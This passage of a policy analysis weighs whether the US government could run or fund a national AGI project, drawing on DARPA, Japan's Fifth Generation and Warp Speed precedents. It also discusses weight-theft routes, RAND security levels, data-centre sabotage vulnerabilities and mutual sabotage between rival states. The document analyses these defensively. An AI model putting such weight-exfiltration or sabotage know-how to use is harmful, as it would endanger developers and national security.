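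On AI, though, the administration has mostly left the companies to organise themselves. Trump met their leaders at the White House around the end of September 2026 and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which they would, in effect, police their own work. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. That opposition makes a forced merger or a ban on private frontier training less likely, because either would restrict the companies far more than ordinary regulation. It doesn't rule out a large public project, since Apollo required little regulation.

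The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is the closest thing to a central federal body for AI. It is supposed to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. It reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

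Some other members have powers that a national project would need. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which the Attorney General must consult about voluntary agreements. Scott Kupor runs the office that sets federal hiring rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote the memorandum that set out much of the case against Anthropic.

The task force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The task force could recommend a national project, and officials of this rank would be well placed to start one. But nobody has announced a research budget or laboratory for it, and its mandate is based on the assumption that America already leads. That assumption is a poor starting point for a crash programme, since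 the Manhattan Project and Apollo both began with the fear of being behind.

The clearest calls for a takeover come from the left and have a different purpose. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that a few untrustworthy executives control a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public should seize their companies without paying for them. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act. The Act is a bad fit because it no longer allows the government to requisition property, and the Constitution would require compensation in any case. Ackerman acknowledges not having known that France paid heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

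A future president or Congress might take up a less drastic version of the idea. Supporters of a takeover and supporters of a race would struggle to agree on a bill now, but a serious accident or a sudden Chinese lead could bring some of them together.

### How often has Washington controlled major inventions?

Another way to estimate the chance of federal control is to look at past technologies. One exploratory forecasting study did this with researcher Bill Anderson-Samways's list of technologies from 1880 to 2023 that are comparable to AGI, such as the car, the computer, the laser and the first synthetic virus. The list has 27.5 cases because some count only in part.

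The study assessed whether the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and using each technology when it first appeared. Projects the government shared with companies or other countries could count. The government scored one-third for the computer, which several groups developed under different arrangements.

| Group of technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
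|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Low to medium cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The study counted a technology as high-cost if it took a share of GDP equal to at least about $1 billion today. Because AGI looks expensive, the study also weighted these cases three times as heavily as the others, which raised the overall figure to 31%. It then combined the wartime and peacetime rates with public forecasts of when AGI might arrive, which gave about 20% if the next ten years are peaceful and 30% if the United States and China are in a cold war.

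These percentages look more precise than they are. If one of the eight high-cost cases had gone the other way, that group's share would have been 25% or 50%. The list dates technologies inconsistently, sometimes from an early breakthrough and sometimes from the first working product. It also leaves out some important technologies, such as CRISPR gene editing. The difference between war and peace might instead be a difference between historical periods, since nearly all the wartime cases fall between 1914 and the end of the Cold War.

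The results also depend on what counts as control. The study found that contractors completed only 22% of the technologies under government control. But it counted the people on the Manhattan Project as government workers, even though companies and universities employed many of them. Under a different rule, contracting would look like a much more common way to get control.

The study presents its figures as rough inputs for a fuller forecast, and they leave out everything specific to AI. The companies' head start is a good reason to put the chance of federal control below 28%, at least while the government shows so little interest in taking over. A war with China would be a good reason to put it higher. The definition also excludes the most likely kind of national project, in which Washington pays for much of the work and gets priority but the companies still make most decisions.

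## Could the government manage frontier AI development?

The government could probably manage a project that left technical decisions to the companies, but would find it much harder to direct frontier research itself. In the 1980s DARPA and the Japanese government each ran a planned programme to build intelligent machines, and both fell well short of their goals. Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme, did much better, partly because officials could specify exactly what they wanted to buy, which nobody can yet do for AGI.

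The most important decisions would be about training runs, and whoever makes them would effectively run the project, whatever their title. A large run can occupy a huge number of chips for months. Researchers have to choose the model's size, data and training method before they know how well the result will work, and they may later have to stop the run or use its chips for a better idea.

### Four ways to run a project

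No law settles who would own the model in each of these designs, so the table gives the most likely arrangement.

| Design | Who decides on training runs | Who owns the model | Likely causes of delay or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One federal laboratory | A federal director, advised by the laboratory's scientists | The government | Hiring, construction, yearly budgets |
| A merged company under a federal director | The director, advised by research chiefs from rival companies | A joint venture | Choosing between the companies' methods and valuing their shares |
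| Rival contractors paid by milestone | Each company | Each company, with a licence for the government | Choosing the contractors and agreeing on what counts as a milestone |
| Advance purchase of results | Each company | Each company, with access for the government | Defining the result |

A federal laboratory would have the simplest chain of command. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wanted a general to lead its proposed AGI cluster and the President's "AI Czar" to oversee it. It also suggested a six-month steering committee of technologists and scientists, modelled on Vannevar Bush's committee of 1940. But a general would depend on researchers to judge a training run, and a single laboratory could spend a year on the wrong method without a rival to expose the mistake. The think tank's plan for several parallel projects would reduce that risk, but it would also split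 the government's chips and leave each project further behind the companies.

A merged company could put the most chips into one training run, but its director would have to choose between research leaders who had competed for years and whose software runs on different chips. Google's experience is fairly encouraging. It merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, in April 2023 and released Gemini, their first major joint model, that December. But Google already owned both laboratories. Merging companies with different owners would take longer, and disputes over money would begin before the research.

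Paying rival contractors by milestone would leave each company in charge of its own research. NASA used this method from 2006 to get new cargo spacecraft, which the companies owned. When Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise the private money it had promised, NASA ended the agreement and gave the unspent funds to another firm. An AGI programme could drop a weak contractor in the same way, but its milestones would be harder to write. It is easy to verify that a spacecraft has reached the space station, but a company can train a model to pass a particular test without making it much more capable in general.

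With an advance purchase, the government promises to buy a result and pays only on delivery. The companies bear the cost of failure, which suits firms as rich as Google better than small ones. The government would need very few AI experts of its own, but it could easily end up paying for a model the companies would have built anyway.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States has already run one large programme to build intelligent machines. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1.0 billion on top of the agency's usual computing research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) is the standard history.

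Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Tools and manufacturing services for researchers were at the bottom, followed by better chips, new computer designs, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. DARPA would advance all the layers together, and progress in each would make the next one possible.

Kahn didn't want to promise particular products, because research is unpredictable. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only if they could see what they would get. Cooper won the argument by offering each service something:

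- a vehicle that could drive itself, for the Army
- an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, for the Air Force
- software to help commanders manage battles, for the Navy

Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in selling the programme to this willingness to name applications. Fear of Japan helped too, since the Japanese government had just started a similar effort.

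The plan now contained two incompatible ideas. Kahn wanted researchers to follow whatever looked promising, while Cooper wanted them to deliver specific technologies by specific dates. DARPA hired Lynn Conway, a prominent chip designer, to combine the two approaches, but all three left in 1985.

Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI work, wanted a single contractor to fit the parts together. Saul Amarel, who took over Kahn's office in 1985, disagreed, reorganised the projects and then spent much of his two years trying to recover money lost to budget cuts. Amarel's successor, Jack Schwartz, doubted that anyone could coordinate work on such a complex technology. He cut support for expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists, because they were making too little progress.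 This may have been a sensible research decision, but the applications Cooper had promised depended on expert systems.

The programme never achieved machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, largely because computer vision and expert systems had fallen short of expectations. But speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. People involved have said that DART, a program for planning military transport, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI.

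DARPA also helped show that computers with thousands of processors working at once could be practical, and AI training now depends on this approach. But the market at the time was small. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic notes that 90% of the machines built by Thinking Machines, DARPA's favourite supplier, went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Alic still thinks it misleading to call the programme a failure, because it had so many aims and no single way to measure them.

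Roland and Shiman blame the erratic management, but they also think the plan could hardly have worked under any manager. Apollo's engineers already had all their components or were close to having them, and the main job was to make them fit together. DARPA was trying to invent its components on a schedule and then connect them. When vision research stalled, everything that relied on it stalled too.

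This is less of a problem for AI today. The leading companies already have working general-purpose models and improve them largely by refining and scaling up known methods. A project that only had to continue this work would be closer to Apollo than to Strategic Computing. If AGI needs an unknown breakthrough, managers would again face DARPA's problem of having to meet a deadline for something that hasn't been invented.

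The Pentagon's current AI office has had four permanent heads in about four years. Such turnover would matter in either case, because a training programme that changed direction with every new director would waste months of computing.

Stephen Squires, who eventually ran the computing office, arguably had the programme's best method. He gave many good ideas a small budget, then increased it for projects that showed they could work on a larger scale, much like paying contractors by milestone. The method also led to his removal in August 1993. Rival manufacturers had complained that year that DARPA favoured Thinking Machines and Intel, which together held about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers. Congress's auditors confirmed that DARPA had not been involved in any major purchase of new machines from those rivals.

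An AGI programme that paid three companies would face the same complaint from every company it left out. It could defend itself by publishing its tests and letting anyone compete, but that would be difficult if the tests were secret.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's trade ministry launched the programme that had alarmed Washington, the Fifth Generation project, in 1982. The project aimed to overtake Western computing with machines that could work out what a user wanted and do it. It relied on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Japan's computer manufacturers lent staff to a central institute, so the project is a rough precedent for a merged AGI laboratory.

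The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Its leaders considered the engineering a success. In their 1992 *Preface* to a volume of evaluations, Uchida and Fuchi wrote that they had solved most of the technical problems and completed a prototype.

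Few people wanted the technology that Japan's Fifth Generation project produced. A June 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese computer companies could use. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Logic programming had seemed a wise choice in 1982, but the industry had since adopted other approaches. The article concluded that Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan, normally considered a strength, had become a liability.

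Some writers dispute this verdict. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project's purpose was basic research for the international community and never industrial competitiveness. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credits it with changing how other governments organised computing research, particularly in Europe, where companies and universities had had little contact. The project also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. These are real benefits, but they would do little to satisfy a Congress that had paid for AGI.

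DARPA changed its plan too often, while Japan kept the same one for too long. The director of an AGI project would have to abandon a failing method within weeks while protecting a promising one from the next budget cut or change of boss. That is hard in a public programme, because politicians tend to fund a project for a specific promise and then judge its manager by whether the promise is met.

Japan had been more successful with an earlier consortium on computer chips, which ran from 1976 to 1980. Its members were trying to catch up with American technology, so they knew roughly what they had to achieve. Two projects can't prove much, but they suggest that a government consortium might find it easier to catch up with a leader than to advance beyond existing technology.

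### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed is the best recent evidence that the US government can still run a crash programme. It began in May 2020 and aimed to provide 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid vaccine, with the first doses by January 2021. Vaccines usually take ten years or more to develop. Pfizer and Moderna finished their clinical trials in ten months, and high-risk Americans began getting vaccinated in December 2020.

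The programme's two leaders were Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive who took charge of the science, and General Gustave Perna, who ran operations. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues stress in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that Slaoui and Perna could make most decisions without asking permission. The two leaders picked six vaccine candidates that others had designed, paid to build manufacturing capacity before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and promised to buy the doses.

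Operation Warp Speed combined direct funding with advance purchases and let companies accept different amounts of help. Moderna took nearly $1 billion of federal money for development. Pfizer paid for its own research and took a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, with payment due only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

Federal help was most useful when companies ran into shortages. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, the State Department sped up visas for technicians, and officials used the Defense Production Act to get supplies. Production was still slower than planned, and companies had delivered only 63 million doses by the end of January 2021.

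The official budget was $18 billion, although some of the people involved put the cost at $26 billion to $30 billion. By one estimate, the pandemic was costing the country $26 billion a day, so even a very wasteful programme would have been worthwhile if it ended the crisis a little sooner.

D'Souza and colleagues suggest that this kind of mission suits a problem with five features: national importance, urgency, a need for unusual coordination, a well-defined technological goal, and a commercial market that won't solve it well enough. Supporters of a national AGI project would say AGI has the first three, but it clearly lacks a well-defined goal. Warp Speed could tell companies what evidence regulators would accept, and there is no equivalent for AGI.

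The commercial market is a bigger problem for their case. D'Souza and colleagues write that an innovation with a ready market "does not raise a problem for a mission to solve". They allow an exception when companies have no reason to hurry. A vaccine maker, for example, might get a similar price whether it finished this year or in five years. AI companies do have a reason to hurry, because they expect to lose customers to whoever finishes first.

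A smaller mission could make more sense if it bought things that AI companies have less reason to provide, such as stronger protection for model weights, safety research they can all use, or work on unfashionable methods. Officials could specify some of these in a contract.

The vaccine research also suggests that the government should choose contractors with different technical approaches, even if some are less promising individually. In D'Souza and colleagues' model of 20 vaccine candidates, the four with the best individual chances had a 63.1% chance of producing at least one success. Three of them used the same technology, so they were likely to fail together. Replacing one of the four with a less promising candidate that used a different technology raised the chance to 65.8%.

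The three leading AI companies use broadly similar methods, so paying all three to pursue AGI would give the government less insurance against failure than it might think. It might gain more by funding one of them and a few teams trying quite different methods, though it would have to accept that most of those teams would fail.

Warp Speed's good management did not last. Slaoui left in February 2021, and the GAO reports that under an agreement that April, the Pentagon was to hand its remaining work to the health department. D'Souza and colleagues think the follow-up work, including developing vaccines for new variants, was much weaker. People will accept very long hours and disrupted routines for a year, but an AGI project would have to last much longer.

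### Yearly budgets and monthly releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The Pentagon normally starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Any detailed description of the model officials wanted to buy would be obsolete before Congress voted on the funding.

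Congress also usually passes its regular spending bills late. It has passed all of them on time for only four fiscal years since 1977. In the other years, some or all agencies have started with no funding or under a stopgap law. The current stopgap law bars new projects and has left the Genesis Mission waiting for its 2027 money.

A six-month wait is annoying for an ordinary research programme but could be disastrous for an AGI project, because the length of tasks AI can complete would more than triple in that time if the trend continued. Even if the project already existed and could keep spending, it would have only last year's budget, while Anthropic's computing costs have been growing about fourfold a year.

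Buying things can take even longer than funding them. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon gave up on JEDI in July 2021 and divided a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. OpenAI released its first GPT model a month before the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, and released ChatGPT a week before the Pentagon awarded the replacement.

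JEDI was unusually bad, and agencies have faster methods. One is an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many federal contracting rules and lets both sides write their own terms. By March 2021, agencies had committed at least $12.5 billion to the Covid response through these agreements, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), and officials gave speed as a major reason. The Pentagon used one in June 2025 to hire OpenAI for up to $200 million. The government can sign a contract with an AI company fairly quickly if it has the money.

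The disadvantage is weaker oversight. GAO found that agencies had failed to label at least $1.6 billion of the agreements as Covid spending. The Pentagon's records showed $7.2 billion going to one management firm, but the firm had passed nearly all of it to five drug companies. Congress might accept weaker oversight in a pandemic, but it would probably be less willing to accept it for a secret AGI project that cost several times as much, especially if the officials choosing the contractors later went to work for them.

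### What would multiyear contracts fix?

The multiyear contracts that the congressional commission recommended would solve a real problem, but only part of it.

Under the Pentagon's usual rules, a multiyear contract commits it to buy something for up to five years. Congress still has to provide money each year, but if it stops, the government pays a cancellation charge. A company could therefore build a data centre or power plant for the project with less fear of losing the government as a customer. If Congress passed a stopgap funding law, work under a contract signed earlier could generally continue, because it would not count as a new project.

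The law normally requires a stable design and a realistic cost estimate. These conditions make sense for submarines, and could also work for land, buildings, electricity and perhaps a guaranteed amount of computing power. But a frontier model has no stable design, and by the fifth year of a contract its original specification would be badly out of date. The contract would have to let researchers change their plans freely and let the project buy newer chips as they appeared.

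Congress could go further and provide several years' money at once. It did this for semiconductors in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which included about $53 billion over five years. Three years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $366 billion, roughly seven times as much. Advance funding would protect the project from stopgap spending laws and make its promises to companies more believable. It would also give Congress less control over a project whose goal lawmakers may not fully understand.

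None of this would improve technical judgement. A well-funded director could still choose the wrong training run, keep it going too long, or lose the researchers who knew how to fix it.

### Is Apollo a better model?

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree with the commission that American leadership in AGI is vital but think the commission chose the wrong precedent. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They prefer the Apollo program as a precedent because it was public, run by civilians and useful for more than weapons.

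Part of their argument is that a secret military project would make Americans suspicious of AI, much as the association with bombs damaged nuclear power. People would then be slower to use AI, and the country would lose much of the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear power also suffered from high construction costs, but they are probably right that secrecy would make public support harder to win. The backlash against data centres suggests that AI companies already have little public goodwill.

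Chessen and Martell also warn that a race to build enormous infrastructure would favour China, which adds power generation much faster than the United States. This is a reasonable worry, but it applies to their own proposal too, since they want a large expansion of American energy production.

Their strongest point is that AGI would be a general-purpose technology, so a country would gain most by using it widely, and inventing it first would not be enough. They want the government to help schools and small businesses use AI, support medical and other civilian applications, improve safety research, collect better data, and fund methods that companies neglect. The last idea fits the evidence from vaccines, because a public programme can add more by trying a different approach than by paying to duplicate an existing one.

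The article gives little detail, though, on how to manage AGI development. It doesn't identify who would direct training runs or own the resulting model. Its seven objectives, which include diplomacy with China, make the proposal look more like the energy programmes of the 1970s than like Apollo, which had one goal that anyone could check. If Roland and Shiman are right about why Apollo worked, it was also less suited to unpredictable research than its reputation suggests. It may be a poor model for deciding what to train next, even if it is a good one for winning public consent.

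### Would a joint venture form, and would it govern AGI better?

Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between the companies and the government, mainly because he thinks AI much smarter than humans would be too dangerous to leave in private hands. In Situational Awareness, he argues that such AI would be the most powerful military technology, and that democracies have good reasons to put elected governments in charge of their armed forces. He points out that the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently meaning the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman. He also thinks competition would push companies to ignore warning signs, and that regulation would be too slow.

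This is a good argument for public control, but a joint venture may still not form, because governments often fail to do what is in the public interest. The comparison with defence contractors also leaves out a large difference in bargaining power. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government, so it can hardly refuse its main customer. The leading AI companies earn most of their money elsewhere, and Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms even though this put a good deal of other business at risk. Since the government has no clear power to force a merger, it would need to pass new legislation or offer the companies something they wanted.

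A joint venture could also be too slow for the emergency Aschenbrenner describes. He imagines leaders who want to delay a training run by three months because the safety results are ambiguous, but then learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He wants a clear chain of command for such decisions, but building one would mean settling who owns the model, combining the companies' systems and choosing a director before the crisis came. Aschenbrenner partly recognises this, and would rather the government started a couple of years early.

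Some of what he wants doesn't require a merger. Congress could give officials the power to stop a dangerous training run or release, require better security, and put government inspectors inside the companies. Oversight would also require expertise the government lacks, but far less than running the research would. A common rule could help all the companies if each refused to slow down unless its competitors did. The main weakness is speed, since officials might still be checking one model when the next was ready.

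Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. Nuclear weapons do harm when somebody launches them, while an AI model can do harm much later, after its developer has released it and many other people have used it. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning about power in the hands of one person. Only the President can order an American nuclear strike, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. The heads of AI companies also make very consequential decisions more or less alone.

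That difference changes what managers would have to do. A bomb project can deliver a weapon to the armed forces, which guard it until a president decides to use it. An AGI project would repeatedly have to decide which models to release, to whom and with what restrictions, and then watch for misuse. Officials would face economic pressure to release models quickly and military pressure to withhold them. A general chosen to meet a construction deadline would not obviously be qualified to resolve that conflict.

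Gibbons's point about sole authority also weakens the case for a single project. Courts, Congress and the habits of constitutional government might restrain whoever controlled it, as Aschenbrenner assumes, but the President can order a nuclear strike without the approval of Congress or a court. A merger would replace several chief executives, who can at least compete with and criticise each other, with one director who answered to one president. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, which would help somewhat but add another delay at the start.

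The historian Adam Tooze argues more broadly, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), that people facing uncertainty reach for historical comparisons that reassure them because they already know how those events turned out. This may help explain why advocates of a crash programme talk about the Manhattan Project, which worked, and rarely mention Strategic Computing or the Fifth Generation, even though those programmes aimed to build intelligent machines.

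## Could a project withstand spies, sabotage and a rival's response?

A project that started now probably couldn't keep its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. The security it would need doesn't yet exist for AI data centres, and the people designing it are aiming for 2028 or 2029. A large project would also be easy to find and perhaps cheap to sabotage. China has too few chips to win a race easily on its own, but it might make up for that by copying the American project's work or slowing the project down.

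### Why would stolen weights be worse than stolen bomb plans?

Soviet agents at Los Alamos gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own until August 1949. Although the spies saved them time, Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make the plutonium, which was the hardest part of the bomb to produce.

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the results of all the computing, data and research that went into training it. RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would need only two other things. The first is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The second is the model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations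 fit together, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights.

A country with few chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model, so the United States might keep some advantage even after a theft. But if the model could do AI research, the thief could use it to help develop the next one.

Weights are easier to protect than bomb secrets in one way, because frontier models take up terabytes and defenders can notice or block a transfer that large. But a researcher can leave with a better training method in their head. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such ideas, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to give some ideas away.

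### What would good enough security look like?

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
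| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

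A national AGI project would be a top-priority target, so it would need SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL5 is therefore a rough target, and a project that reached it could still have its model weights stolen.

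Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a more detailed design in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. They assume an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

In their design, the whole research network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in smaller enclaves that run only approved software, and the rate at which data can leave is physically limited. At one megabyte a second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks to leak out.

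This is a serious problem for a project that wants to pool the companies' chips. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and any transfer above the limit has to go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, as companies do now. No existing site has nearly enough power for all the chips, so the project might have to choose between using them all and protecting the result.

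The chips are another obstacle. Some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who controlled that processor might get around them. Manufacturers also don't design their protections to withstand physical tampering. Better hardware takes years to develop, which is one reason the task force is trying to influence chip designs now. Its goal is that, from 2028 or 2029, companies will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

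### How far away are the companies and the government?

In December 2026, two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the same reviews placed both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

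Anthropic's own statements are more convincing than the leak, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own security weaknesses. In an August risk report, the company said its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer had good enough security against them.

Less capable attackers have also gained access to AI companies' models and accounts. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that a security start-up took over two OpenAI employees' accounts that July. Neither source says that weights were stolen, and using a model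 is very different from copying it. But a foreign intelligence service would have far more time and money than these groups did.

Government sites already have some of these protections. SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and laboratories such as Los Alamos have guards, cleared staff and isolated networks. But government ownership doesn't guarantee security. RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A federal AGI laboratory would also buy its chips and electrical equipment from the same suppliers as the companies, and no site big enough to train a frontier model is known to meet SL5.

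Public money might be better spent on securing AI companies than on building a laboratory to compete with them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to develop what that level requires. The companies underinvest in security because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft. A contracting programme could pay them to do more without interfering in their research.

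### What did the investigators find at a data centre?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed public investigation of how spies and saboteurs could attack a national project. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, former intelligence officers, AI researchers and data centre builders. In November 2024 they toured a data centre that housed AI clusters, accompanied by former special forces operators and intelligence professionals who looked for ways to attack it.

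One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy an essential component of the facility, which Harris and Harris value at about $2 billion. The site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months and possibly a year. Harris and Harris removed details of the attack from the public version of their report. Protecting against it would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, so the weakness is alarming mainly because nobody had dealt with it.

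Other problems would take years to fix. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could give saboteurs access. Servers also have small controllers that monitor things like temperature and power, and keep running when the main machine is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the chips for these controllers. An attacker who compromised them could interfere with a very large number of AI servers, and inspecting the equipment on arrival might not reveal the tampering. American factories could eventually replace some of these suppliers, but a project that started this year would have to use the parts already available.

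Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could sometimes make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said managers had left them unfixed for months.

Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on the judgement of anonymous sources. Many of them spent their careers attacking or defending secret sites, which makes them well qualified to spot weaknesses but perhaps too quick to suspect spying. Because of the redactions, outsiders also cannot check the attack that would cost $20,000. Some cases are better documented, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI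 trade secrets for Chinese firms, but one engineer's theft falls far short of showing that every leading company has been penetrated.

China's lag of a few months is weak evidence against such widespread theft, because a country could know every American method and still lack the chips to use them.

Harris and Harris's findings on sabotage also make it harder to decide where to put a project. They want new data centres far from cities, where spies would be easier to notice. Intelligence specialists also told them that the links between distant sites would be too vulnerable. But a project with a single site could lose everything to one successful attack, whereas a company with many data centres could move its work. If saboteurs disabled the secure site, managers would have to stop work or continue somewhere with weaker protection, where theft might be easier.

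### Would rivals let a project finish?

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from most Americans, but an AGI project would be visible even to commercial satellites. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any country that openly tried to build superintelligence first, and they think this would end the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

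If the United States announced such a project, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to act early. They would expect China to lose badly if the project succeeded, because Washington could then dictate terms, and China would also suffer if the Americans lost control of what they had built. In either case, waiting until the project finished would be too late. China could begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack data centres or power stations if nothing else worked. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

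Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace if both sides understood it, and that a US Manhattan Project would upset it. If they are right, Washington could find the money, chips and researchers for a project and still be unable to complete it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas nobody has agreed on what separates a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial training run. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise problems of this kind in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A country might respond too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over a commercial product if it acted on suspicion.

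*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that deterrence would also require the main projects to be secure enough to keep models from terrorists, but open enough for rival states to watch and damage them. Huge clusters of chips are visible today, but if researchers found a way to reach AGI with much less computing power, rivals might not know what to attack.

Even a successful attack might only delay a project, because the companies have many data centres and could repair or replace the damaged one. China might also decide that falling behind was less dangerous than facing the US response to an attack on American soil.

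Harris and Harris accept that China would try to disrupt an American project but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same response, so leaving the work to companies wouldn't make the country safer. They want the project to include offensive operations from the start, to delay China's progress while the United States secured its own.

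American companies have pursued AGI openly for years, and no large Chinese attack on an American AI data centre has become public. Perhaps Chinese leaders don't believe the companies' forecasts, fear retaliation, or prefer to copy the results. Any of these could change if the US government announced a race, and American sabotage in China would give Beijing a direct reason to retaliate. A contracting programme would probably look less threatening than a fortified national laboratory, because it would closely resemble what the companies already do.

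### Do the reasons for racing undercut themselves?

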